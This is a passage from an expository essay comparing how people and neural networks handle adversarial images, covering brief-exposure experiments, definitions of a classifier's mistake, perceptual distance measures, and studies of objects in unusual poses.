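For a step of 10 cm at a distance of 2 metres, θ is 0.1 radians, or nearly 6 degrees. People do see the face turn and follow them. The extra views contain evidence that the mask is hollow, but a lifetime of seeing convex faces outweighs it. Close up, with both eyes open, the mask usually looks hollow again.

Recent experience can mislead people as well. *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 22 people at York University in Canada stared at the centre of a screen while stripes drifted left or right. The stripes drifted for 30 seconds at first, and for three seconds in later top-ups. An object then appeared for a tenth of a second, and participants clicked where its centre had been. After rightward motion they placed it 0.20 degrees further left than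 before, and after leftward motion 0.13 degrees further right. The difference between the two, 0.33 degrees, is about 3.5 mm on a screen 60 cm away.

The object's pixels were the same each time, so the change must have come from what the person had seen earlier. In the notation above, a person's answer is a function of a series of images, h(xₜ, xₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₂, …), rather than of the current image alone, h(xₜ). The team also recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a late stage of the visual system important for recognising objects. The position they could read from those cells shifted in the same direction, by 0.84 degrees. The shift was 0.019 degrees in SlowFast, a network trained on video, and practically zero in a network with feedback loops.

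Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026), which reported the study's publication in *Current Biology*, treated the missing illusion as a shortcoming of the networks. It is a shortcoming for someone who wants to model the brain, but as a test of robustness the result favours the networks, because their estimates of the object's position stayed put while people's moved. Yakubovskaya and colleagues suggest that such biases may be a side effect of keeping perception stable in a changing world, but their experiment did not measure any benefit. Some networks do have a memory of this sort. *IT Duration Coding Reflects Stimulus History, and Video ANNs Qualitatively Approximate This Computation*, a 2026 talk by Chuaqui, Dunnhofer and Kar from the same laboratory, describes video networks that roughly reproduce another effect of earlier images on the monkey cortex.

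### Moving before a picture and moving round an object

Most adversarial images in experiments on people are flat pictures on a screen, and the argument from movement often goes wrong when applied to them. A person can move as freely in front of a photograph as in front of a real panda, but the movement does not provide the same information.

When the zoo visitor moves her head 10 cm, the real panda shifts by half a degree against the bamboo, because each point's shift depends partly on its distance from her. A few steps also bring into view an ear or a flank that was hidden. In a photograph, the panda and the bamboo lie on the same flat sheet, so a single formula with eight parameters gives the new position of every point, whatever it shows. Walking past the photograph also reveals no hidden parts of the panda.

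Movement still has some use when a viewer looks at a picture. She sees finer detail of the print or screen when she leans in, and a squashed version of the same picture when she looks from one side. Fixations and the drift that Rucci studied pick out fine detail on paper just as they do on fur. These movements give her new samples of the picture's surface, some of which may weaken or blur a perturbation, but they don't give her a new view of the animal.

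People nevertheless resist adversarial photographs. Elsayed and colleagues state that viewers with no time limit generally keep the original label, but they rely mainly on their own judgement and on an email survey of 13 people about one image of a spider. Veerabadran and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment in which people had unlimited time to decide whether a picture showed a cat or a dog. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. People chose the wrong animal on 13.5% of the adversarial images and on 8.9% of control images with the same kind of perturbation turned upside down. The specific pattern therefore added fewer than five errors per hundred pictures.

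Networks did much worse than people on similar images. In the 2018 experiment, the attackers tested two networks that they had not used to make the images, and perturbations of 32 or 40 steps fooled these networks between 57% and 89% of the time. Like these networks, the people were not the attack's direct target. The retina model may have made the images somewhat harder for people than a standard attack would, but people still were not fooled by most of them.

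People in the cat-or-dog test could not move around the animals in the pictures, so such movement cannot explain why they got so many of the pictures right. Neither can parallax, the turning shadow or any other benefit that depends on seeing a new side or depth of the object.

Several other explanations remain possible. People could look at one part of the picture after another, and feedback in their brains had time to work. They may also have learned, from years of watching real cats move, which features of a cat stay the same from one view to the next. That learning could explain their performance even if they kept still during the test. As mentioned earlier, an attack aimed at a person's own visual system might also succeed where one designed for another system fails.

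### Restricting the person or giving the machine more views

The objection is strongest when a study compares people viewing the world naturally with a network given single images. It is somewhat weaker when people look freely at the same still picture as the network, because their remaining advantages are extra looking time, eye movements and past learning. Some of these might matter a great deal, but critics have to show that they do.

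One remedy is to restrict how people see, either by showing them images briefly or by having them look through one eye with their head fixed. Such restrictions can greatly affect performance, as in the frame-rate test in *Time Blindness*, where the same people went from near-perfect scores to zero. But a short exposure removes several advantages at once, so if people start making errors, the experimenter cannot tell from the exposure alone whether they needed more eye movements or more time for feedback. Laboratory restrictions also cannot remove what people learned before the experiment.

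The other remedy is to give the machine more views, either several glimpses of a flat picture, to match free viewing, or video from a camera that moves around an object, to match natural viewing. Researchers would have to check that the machine can combine the views, because many models do poorly on video of moving dots.

They would also have to decide what the attacker may do with the added views. A one-second clip of 30 frames, each 224 by 224 pixels, contains more than 4.5 million colour values. If the attacker may alter every frame separately, the machine gets more evidence, but the attacker also gets 30 times as many values to change as in a single image. An attacker who can only paint the object cannot alter each frame separately.

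## The view that the standard should be the correct answer, not the human observer

Some researchers want to score machines against the correct answer, and treat human sight only as a convenient way of finding it, because people can misidentify what they see. If a zoo visitor at dusk mistakes a panda for a badger, scoring a network against her answer would mark "badger" right and "panda" wrong.

Elsayed and colleagues took this view because they wanted to make adversarial images that fool people. They define an adversarial image as one that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. They don't require the machine's answer to differ from a person's or the change to be invisible, though people often assume one or the other. Let g(x) be the correct label for a picture x and, as before, let f(x) be the machine's label and h(x) a person's. If a mistake meant any answer that differs from the person's,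 an altered picture x′ could fool a person only when h(x′) ≠ h(x′), which is never true. Requiring invisibility would also rule out fooling people, since a change that makes someone see a cat as a dog has altered what she sees.

Their example of a task with an objective answer is deciding whether a number is prime. Most people who saw 8,051 for one second would have to guess. It is not prime, because it equals 83 × 97, and a machine that gets this right should not be scored lower for disagreeing with people's guesses.

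### Two formulas for a mistake

Borji writes the usual definition with D for the distance between two pictures:

D(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

He proposes a broader one:

g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x).

The second formula has no distance limit, so any change qualifies, however visible, as long as the correct answer stays the same and the machine gets it wrong. Borji adds that agreement with the human response is irrelevant here, and that g should come from experts or physical measurement rather than the average person.

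A bright sticker on a stop sign changes some pixel values by far more than a budget of 8/255 allows. If a camera system then misreads the sign, it has failed only under the second formula, because the sign is still a stop sign.

Tilting a picture has a similar effect. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. For each picture, they tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift to find one that the network got wrong, a search that requires no gradient. Accuracy fell from 76% to 31% on ImageNet and from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10. Anyone would notice a 30-degree tilt, but it doesn't change the correct answer. The team also found that resistance to small pixel changes gave little protection against rotation.

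The first formula can also count correct answers as errors. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that altering a few pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. If a network then answers "5", the formula counts it as wrong only because the label y is still 3.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, recommend comparing the machine's answer with g(x′), the correct label of the altered picture. This gives the same result as the usual definition when the machine was right about the original and the alteration does not change the correct label. The comparison is difficult in practice because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, researchers usually have no labels for altered pictures.

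Researchers can avoid that difficulty by setting a distance limit, so that any picture close enough to a labelled one gets the same label without anyone looking at it. According to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended this setup as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer's team, which included Goodfellow, concluded that the best solutions so far had not carried over.

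### Pixel distance and perceived difference

Many researchers also treat a small pixel distance as a sign that people will not notice the change. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this on 42 people with photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants strengthened a change step by step and stopped when the picture first looked different from the original. If people judged difference by some pixel distance, all the pictures they stopped at would be equally far from the original by that measure.

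In two of the tests on the cat image, each step shifted the red value of 288 pixels by one. The median participant noticed the change after 37 steps when the pixels lay around the eyes, but only after 62 when they were scattered at random. The standard pixel distances do not depend on where the altered pixels are, so none of them can explain this result. Area also mattered. People noticed a shift of 12 steps in a large square but needed 35 steps in a small rectangle, although under the usual budget a 12-step change is smaller wherever it occurs.

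Tramèr and colleagues explain that finding a perfect distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, every picture would be closer to all pictures of its own kind than to any picture of another kind. One labelled example of each kind would then be enough to classify everything, because a new picture would always be nearest to the example of its own kind.

An imperfect measure of the distance between two pictures may still be better than counting pixel changes. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which compares how a network's inner layers respond to the two pictures. The researchers checked LPIPS against human judgements and found that it matched them most closely when the network was AlexNet, from 2012.

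Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, ask whether a successful attack alters the features that people use. They used maps, made with human participants, of the parts of each picture that matter for recognition, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. For 283 networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they searched for the smallest change that altered the network's answer, then measured how well the location of the change matched the map.

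More accurate networks needed larger changes (rank correlation 0.70), but those changes matched the human maps less well (−0.53). The most accurate network, which was right on 89.6% of ImageNet pictures, had a match of −0.15, while one that was right on 79.0% had a match of 0.38. Networks the team trained to use the mapped features did well on both measures.

Linsley and colleagues want attacks to hit these features because such attacks should also affect people, which would make the attacks easier to spot and less useful. This reasoning again uses the human observer as the standard. If only the correct answer matters, the machine's error still counts when the attack also fools a person. The maps also show where people find useful evidence, but that is not enough to predict whether a particular change there would mislead them.

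### Asking people whether a picture looks altered

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested directly whether people notice the changes made by six attacks that have no pixel limit and are supposed to look natural. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use an image generator to redraw parts or all of the picture. Each of 346 people rated 50 altered and 50 untouched pictures on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

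An attack passed if the evidence showed that the two average ratings differed by no more than 0.2 points. This is stricter than failing to find a difference, which can happen because a study is too small. All six attacks failed this test. The least noticeable one averaged −0.52, against 0.59 for untouched pictures, and fooled the target network on only 8% of the pictures. The attack that fooled the network most often, on 92%, averaged −1.69 and was the easiest to notice.

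In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), people who saw a picture altered by one of the recolouring attacks beside its original chose the altered one as more realistic 47.6% of the time. The same attack did much worse in the SCOOTER test, where it averaged −1.67. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a robust network, which may have forced the attack to make larger changes.

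Software was a poor substitute for the human raters. A combined score from eight automatic measures of image quality ranked the most noticeable attack first. Among 15 measures that compare an altered picture with its original, even the one that best matched people's judgments rarely had a correlation with them above 0.3.

### Whether attackers need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues question whether invisibility matters. In 2018 they looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. In their examples of more plausible attacks, the attacker faces other limits.

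| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| The change must be undetectable | No compelling case |
| The original content must survive | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The result must not look suspicious | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| The picture must carry a certain message | Sending an advertisement as an image to get past a spam filter |
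| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. Either method works from every angle and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

Resistance to small changes may not help against visible ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network that held the record for resisting small changes to handwritten digits. They could fool it every time by altering only the background, which left the digits readable. Drawing a random line across the picture also fooled it, after a median of six tries.

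Their argument is about security, and they exclude research that aims to imitate biological vision. Attackers can also benefit from subtlety, because a less obvious attack may go unnoticed for longer. Goodfellow adds in the same paper that small changes can reveal basic faults in networks. The case against invisibility therefore does not affect the crocodile conjecture, but it shows that high robust accuracy is weak evidence of safety against real attackers.

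People still limit what the attacker can do in several of these examples, since a guard may become suspicious and a viewer may give up on a badly distorted video. But they do not decide whether the machine's answer was right.

### Where the correct answer comes from

The main objection to the correct-answer standard is that, for photographs, the correct answer usually comes from people, so a machine scored against it is often still scored against human judgment. Tramèr and colleagues asked people to label their altered digits and accepted a new label when more than 70% agreed on it. Fazlija and colleagues build the most common human label into their definition of a successful attack. Even Elsayed and colleagues assume that the label people gave the original photograph stays correct after a small change.

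Defenders can reply that the person who labels a picture has advantages over the person tested on it. The labeller sees the original picture, can take her time, and may be an expert. ImageNet includes categories such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", which Elsayed and colleagues thought typical people might not recognise, so they merged the breeds into "dog" for their experiment. An ordinary observer can therefore be wrong by the standard of a better-informed one. This reply holds only when someone has better evidence than the person being tested. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who try to fool people with unlimited time will need something better than human labels to establish the correct answer.

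When a picture shows a real object, the correct answer can be checked without relying on how people see the picture. A stop sign is still a stop sign even if every passing driver misreads it, and anyone can confirm this by inspecting it up close. A computer-generated picture of a 3D object also has a known answer, because its maker chose the object before rendering it. In both cases, people and machines can misidentify the same object, and a test could find that the machine is more accurate than people.

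An edited picture that shows nothing real, however, has no object to check an answer against. If an artist blends a cat with a dog until half of viewers say cat and half say dog, the only evidence is the viewers' answers, or perhaps the artist's intention. Elsayed and colleagues call it philosophically difficult to define the true category of such a picture.

An adversarial photograph of a panda falls between these cases, because a real panda stood in front of the camera but an attacker later altered the pixel values. If the correct answer is the animal that was photographed, it remains "panda" even if the attacker repaints the whole picture as a gibbon. That standard suits a system meant to recover the original from a damaged copy, but it is a strange test of sight. The correct answer could instead be what the picture shows now, which can change, but then somebody has to look at the picture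 to decide. The two answers usually agree when perturbations are small, so researchers can often avoid choosing between them.

### Pictures that machines can read and people cannot

A supermarket scanner can read a barcode that a shopper cannot. The correct answer is the product number the code was printed to represent, and nobody considers the scanner faulty for reading more than people do.

Photographs may contain comparable information. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks learn patterns that predict the label well, even though people cannot understand them and small perturbations easily disturb them. They tested this by building training data that contained only such patterns, and networks trained on it still classified pictures well, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) recounts. *Adversarial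 Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) qualifies this with evidence that these patterns are typically closely linked to larger ones that people can interpret.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a strict human standard would require a machine to ignore useful evidence because people cannot see it. The correct-answer standard lets the machine use that evidence, though relying on it is risky when an attacker can easily fake it.

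Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack by making large changes that leave the machine's correct answer in place:

D(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y.

On CIFAR-10, the pictures turned into coloured noise while the network kept giving the original label with almost complete confidence. At one attack strength, a second network, not used to make the pictures, recognised only 48.5% of them. Random noise of the same size reduced its accuracy further, to about 15%, so the attack had preserved some of the object. A pilot test with people also suggested a large gap between them and the attacked network, but the evidence is thin because only five people took part.

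If the correct answer is whatever the original photograph showed, a perfect score on such pictures looks like better-than-human sight, but the attacker knew that answer and used the network's own gradient to keep the network giving it. A second network gave ImageNet pictures their original label only about 10% of the time, and never at the largest changes tested. Unlike a barcode, which different scanners can read, most of these pictures were readable only to the network the attacker had used to make them.

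## How people do when they get only a brief look

Brief viewing makes the comparison with machines fairer because it is closer to a network's single pass over one frame. If people become much easier to fool when they get only a brief look, some of their usual robustness must come from what they do with the extra time.

### What the short exposure and the mask prevent

Experimenters can easily prevent people from scanning a picture by showing it for only 40 to 200 milliseconds. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to start a saccade (a rapid eye movement), so the picture is gone before their gaze can land on a second point.

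Feedback is harder to prevent. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, cite evidence that signals run mostly forward through the visual system for about the first 80 milliseconds, and that feedback begins only after that. Exchanges with the front of the brain, which helps to direct attention and eye movements, probably take at least 150 milliseconds. The mask is meant to disrupt the feedback. On the usual account, the mask's forward signals reach the early stages of the visual system while feedback about the picture is still arriving, and they replace the activity that the feedback would have refined.

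Geirhos and colleagues followed this procedure, showing each image for 200 milliseconds and having observers click on one of 16 categories. Wichmann and Geirhos explain that 200 milliseconds allows a single fixation, that the mask minimizes feedback, and that observers had to respond quickly so that they would report what they saw rather than what they worked out.

The match with a one-pass network is still imperfect. An exposure of 200 milliseconds leaves time for some feedback before the mask appears, and the typical answer in that experiment came 863 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A short exposure also gives the brain a poorer signal than a network gets, because the eye's responses are noisy and a longer look averages out some of the noise, while a network always receives exact pixel values. People who fail at 40 milliseconds may therefore lack good evidence, time for feedback,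 or both.

In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) tested whether shorter looks make people's mistakes more like a machine's. They used six exposures from 8.3 to 267 milliseconds, each with a mask, and gave observers 800 milliseconds to tap one of eight categories on a touchscreen. Each observer completed 5,760 trials. If feedback explained why people and networks fail on different pictures, error consistency between them should have risen as the exposure shrank. It never exceeded 0.4, the level earlier experiments had found with longer exposures.

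Observers who saw a picture for only 17 milliseconds were right 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The comparison of errors suggests that a mask can lower people's accuracy to a network's level without making them see like a network. That comparison used noisy and blurred pictures, because the networks make almost no mistakes on clean ones, so the result may not hold for undistorted photographs.

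### Cats, dogs and an upside-down perturbation

Elsayed and colleagues used brief viewing to test whether adversarial images made to fool machines affect people at all. With unlimited time, people label nearly all of these images correctly, so a small effect would be hard to detect. A very short exposure causes errors even on unaltered photographs, so the experimenters could test whether a perturbation changed how many errors people made and which wrong answers they gave.

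The team attacked ten networks at once through a model of the retina's blur that they based on the observer's distance to the screen and on measurements of macaque vision. For the main test, they kept only images that fooled all ten. The images came from three pairs of categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, and broccoli or cabbage. Each session used one pair and four conditions.

| Condition | Example | Largest change (ε) | Is a correct answer available? |
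|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A cat | None | Yes |
| Adversarial | A cat with a perturbation towards "dog" | 32 | Yes |
| Flipped | The same cat with the perturbation upside down | 32 | Yes |
| Neither answer right | An aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" | 40 | No |

These perturbations were large enough to see. The team first compressed each picture's pixel values into the range 40 to 215, so that no change would push a value below 0 or above 255. A shift of 32 steps was therefore about 18% of the compressed range.

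The 38 observers sat 61 cm from the screen and looked at a cross in its centre. A picture about 15 cm wide then appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten random high-contrast masks followed for 20 milliseconds each, and the observer pressed one of two labelled buttons. Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials. Many took part in sessions with more than one pair, so the groups in the next table overlap. The table's last two columns give the accuracy of two other networks, which the team had not used to make the images.

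| Pair | People tested | Less accurate on adversarial than plain | Less accurate on adversarial than flipped | Networks, flipped | Networks, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 | 93% and 95% | 8.7% and 6.0% |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 | 91% and 92% | 9.4% and 6.9% |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | 85% and 94% | 13% and 17% |

People were less accurate on adversarial images than on flipped ones for all three pairs. The evidence was strong for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Veerabadran and colleagues, who include most of the 2018 team, report the effect size for what appears to be the same experiment, with 38 people and identical group sizes. The average error rate was higher on adversarial images by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Cohen's d was 0.66, meaning the gap was about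 two-thirds of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

In the same comparison, the two networks lost between 72 and 89 percentage points of accuracy. People lost far less, even with so little time to look.

### What the controls rule out

The flipped condition serves as a control, because any visible pattern might make a picture harder to recognise. Turning a perturbation upside down keeps its strength and texture almost unchanged, but it no longer lines up with the edges and surfaces in the picture. If people had made more errors only because the pictures were noisy, the upright and flipped perturbations should have caused equally many errors.

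Veerabadran and colleagues point out that the flipped condition does not rule out another explanation. An aligned perturbation may hide the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the muzzle, while a flipped one falls elsewhere. An observer who could not make out the cat would then press "dog" more often without seeing anything dog-like.

The condition with no right answer addresses that possibility more directly. An aeroplane is neither a cat nor a dog, so the attack could not work by hiding a feature such as a muzzle. The attackers pushed half of such pictures towards one option and half towards the other, so an observer who guessed, or who preferred "cat", would choose the attackers' target 50% of the time on average. Observers chose it significantly more often than that for all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables.

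A reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues objected that cats and dogs look alike in a brief flash, which might explain the results. That similarity could cause errors, but it would cause them in the flipped condition too. It also doesn't explain why an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" attracted more "dog" answers than one perturbed towards "cat".

### What survives the criticism

Wichmann and Geirhos accept that perturbations of this size are more than arbitrary noise to people, but they dispute the common reading of the experiment, that people have adversarial images in the same sense as machines. Observers got only about 75% of the answers right to begin with, and the categories in each pair were related. The limit of 32 steps is also more than twelve times the 1% limit in the crocodile conjecture. Finally, the pictures spanned 14 degrees of the visual field, while the central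 part of the fovea covers about two, so people saw much of each picture with blurred vision.

The low starting accuracy matters most for interpretation. Suppose an observer recognises a share r of the pictures and guesses between two answers on the rest. Accuracy a is then

a = r + (1 − r)/2, which gives r = 2a − 1.

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to recognising half the pictures and guessing on the other half. The perturbation could then have changed some of the guesses without changing the answer for any picture the observer had recognised. A rise of 4 to 9 errors per hundred pictures would mean that it changed the outcome of 8 to 18 of every hundred guesses.

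Reaction times offer mixed evidence on this. When neither answer was right, the bias towards the target was significant among people's fastest answers but not their slowest. Elsayed and colleagues take the fast answers as a sign of confidence, and confidence does not fit well with mere tie-breaking. But when the right answer was available, people tended to respond more slowly to adversarial images, as though the original object and the added pattern were competing.

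A perturbation computed entirely from artificial networks can push people's hurried choices slightly in the same direction as the networks'. This is the finding that survives, and it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In a later talk, *Adversarial examples for humans*, Elsayed (2021) said the changes were "very obvious to humans" and affected people much less than models.

It is less certain that the effect depends on the short exposure. In the talk, Elsayed showed a picture of a spider that most observers called a snake after a brief look, though nobody would after a longer one. But only six people saw that picture briefly, and the team selected it as a striking case. The untimed cat-or-dog test by Veerabadran and colleagues is better evidence. The gap between adversarial and flipped images was 4.6 points there, within the 4 to 9 points found with brief viewing. With unlimited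 time, people made far fewer errors overall, but not clearly fewer of the extra errors due to the perturbation's alignment. The comparison is rough, because the untimed test used different participants, recruited online, and only one pair of categories.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest two explanations for why people are robust when they have plenty of time. Feedback may make their vision more robust in general, or they may still be vulnerable, but to different images from those that fool one-pass networks. Longer exposures alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the images would still come from an attack on one-pass networks.

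### Objects in unusual poses

The benefit of time is much clearer when the difficulty comes from the object's orientation. Ollikka and colleagues collected 3D computer models of 51 kinds of object, including a guitar, an airliner and a cannon, and rendered each in 180 random orientations against a blank background. They used the network EfficientNet to select 147 pictures: 51 of upright objects, 51 of objects in unusual poses that the network classified correctly, and 45 of objects in unusual poses that it misclassified. The observer chose between the correct label and one of EfficientNet's incorrect predictions.

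Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and twelve others saw each for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed each picture. All 24 then saw the same pictures again without the noise or a time limit, and took two seconds on average to answer. The researchers gave the same choices to five vision-only networks and several vision-language models.

| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
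|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

If people guess whenever they fail to recognise an object, the formula above implies that they recognised about 40% of the objects in unusual poses at 40 milliseconds, 77% at 150 milliseconds and 98% with unlimited time. A poor signal alone probably doesn't explain the low score at 40 milliseconds, because the same people did well on upright objects at that exposure. However, an unfamiliar pose may require a better signal.

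Eye movements cannot explain the 18.6-point rise in accuracy between 40 and 150 milliseconds, nearly two-thirds of the total gain, because both exposures are too short for people to move their eyes. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the visual system uses the extra time to gather more evidence or to send feedback between its stages. Some of the remaining 10.5 points may come from looking at one part of the object after another, and some may come from other changes in the untimed test, where people had already glimpsed each picture and could see the two labels while they looked.

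### Equal scores and different mistakes

People who saw each picture for 40 milliseconds scored almost the same as SWAG, which was trained on 3.6 billion images, but this was partly because of how the researchers mixed the pictures. The five image-only networks averaged 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% on those it had got wrong, while people did about equally well on both sets at every exposure time. People at 40 milliseconds would therefore have scored above the networks if the collection had included more of the poses EfficientNet got wrong, and below them if it had included fewer.

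The selection therefore made the test harder for networks, but it explains only part of their disadvantage against people with unlimited time. Even on the poses that EfficientNet had recognised, SWAG reached only 82%, while these people were nearly perfect.

Error consistency was also significantly higher among the networks than between the networks and people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds. All the networks mistook a stretcher in one picture for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognized it from its overall structure. People had more trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which the networks could do from the fine pattern on the jellyfish's body. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely on structure when they get only a brief look, while networks rely on detail, though they acknowledge that testing this properly would require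 changing an object's texture separately from its structure.

In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash came within about a percentage point of the accuracy of people with unlimited time. Other models of that period were far behind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%, and Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8%, slightly worse than guessing. The objects came from a public website, so Gemini may have been trained on some of them, or it may have learned from more pictures of rotated objects. It may also have used the two labels to reconsider the picture, as a person can. Gemini reached this accuracy from single still images, so a machine does not need to see an object move during the test to recognise it in a strange pose.

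### More time with the same still picture

The people in these experiments did not need movement either. Someone who looks for two seconds at a picture of a stretcher seen end-on cannot find out how long it is by stepping to one side.

Viewing time and movement are therefore separate factors, and measuring both takes four conditions: a brief and a long look at something still, and a brief and a long look at something moving. Let A stand for accuracy in each. The effect of time on still pictures is

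A(long, still) − A(brief, still),

which was 29 points for the unusual poses, counting 40 milliseconds as brief and unlimited time as long. The effect of movement during a long look is

A(long, moving) − A(long, still).

For those poses, movement could add at most 1.1 percentage points, because people already scored 98.9% on the still pictures. It could help much more during a brief look, as it did when people recognised Johansson's walking figures from a fifth of a second of film.

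## Whether people pick up anything from a machine's adversarial images

People who see an image only briefly rely on faint evidence because they lack better evidence. Experimenters can get a similar effect with unlimited viewing time by asking a question that the visible object does not settle. For *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone told people about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess what it had answered. The images came from attacks designed without considering human vision, whereas Elsayed and colleagues had built a model of the retina into their attack.

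The eight experiments used five sets of images. Participants were recruited online, 200 for each of the first seven experiments and 400 for the last. Two of the sets contained fooling images, which are patterns with no obvious object in them that a network confidently labels as an object. Some are abstract designs, such as a golden blob that the network AlexNet labels a bagel, and others look like television static. The other three sets contained altered pictures of real things: handwritten digits, photographs with a changed patch in one corner, and computer-generated objects with surfaces altered so that a network misclassified them from several angles.

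Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated average agreement from the same data. The last column below shows the share of people whom Zhou and Firestone counted as agreeing with the machine more often than chance.

| Images | Options | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
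| Abstract patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Abstract patterns, asked "What is this?" | 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Television static | Eight pictures to match to a label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Handwritten digits | Nine digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| Photographs with a changed patch | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
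| 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The last column suggests nearly universal agreement, but the averages show much less. Someone who picks among 48 labels at random will match the network on one picture in 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. Random picking produces exactly one match about 37% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time. As Dujmović and colleagues point out, about 45% of blindfolded participants would therefore count as above chance. None of the 335 people in the two tests with 48 labels matched the network on as many as half of the pictures.

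In the reviews published with *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Firestone defended the count by comparing it to a study of dieting, where the average weight loss shows how well a diet works, but the share of dieters who lost any weight is enough to refute a claim that the diet is useless. He wanted to refute a claim by the makers of the fooling images, who had described some as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Dujmović and colleagues replied that the makers had claimed only that such images can exist, and that Zhou and Firestone had gone further by writing of "surprisingly universal agreement". The averages show that the images as a group did mean something to people, which supports Firestone's narrower point, but they do not support universal agreement.

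*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post, reanalyzes the same data and counts people as passing only if their score is too high to attribute to luck. The share who pass falls from 98% to 81% in the first experiment and from 91% to 31% in the second. With television static it falls from 81% to 8%, though this is a harsh test because each person made only eight choices. The digit experiment has a more serious problem, because most people answered "8" whatever the network had answered.

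### Guessing an answer without sharing it

Many of Zhou and Firestone's participants were asked to predict a machine's mistake, which they could do without being tempted to make it themselves. A teacher can often predict in the same way that a pupil will add 1/2 and 1/3 and get 2/5. In the digit experiment, people had to say which digit the machine had mistaken the picture for, so they could not give the digit they saw. Their answers show what they thought might have misled a machine.

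The photographs with a changed patch are an even clearer case. The attackers altered about 2% of the pixels, near the border, and the patch sometimes looked like a miniature version of the target. One picture showed a subway train that a network called a milk can. A participant choosing between "milk can" and a random label could see the train, notice something like a milk can in the corner, and easily guess the machine's answer.

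For the abstract patterns, the instruction to think like a machine made little difference. Agreement was 10.1% when people guessed the machine's label and 10.0% when they labelled the picture themselves. But even people asked "What is this?" had to pick one of 48 answers. Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that people truly recognised most of the images. They compare the experience to seeing a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as though it is a dog. An ordinary classifier's output cannot show that difference, because it is always a label from a fixed list.

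A few of the patterns were easy to recognize. The one labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, so people's agreement with the network on that image shows only that the network had learned what such a fence looks like.

### Wrong answers that also fit

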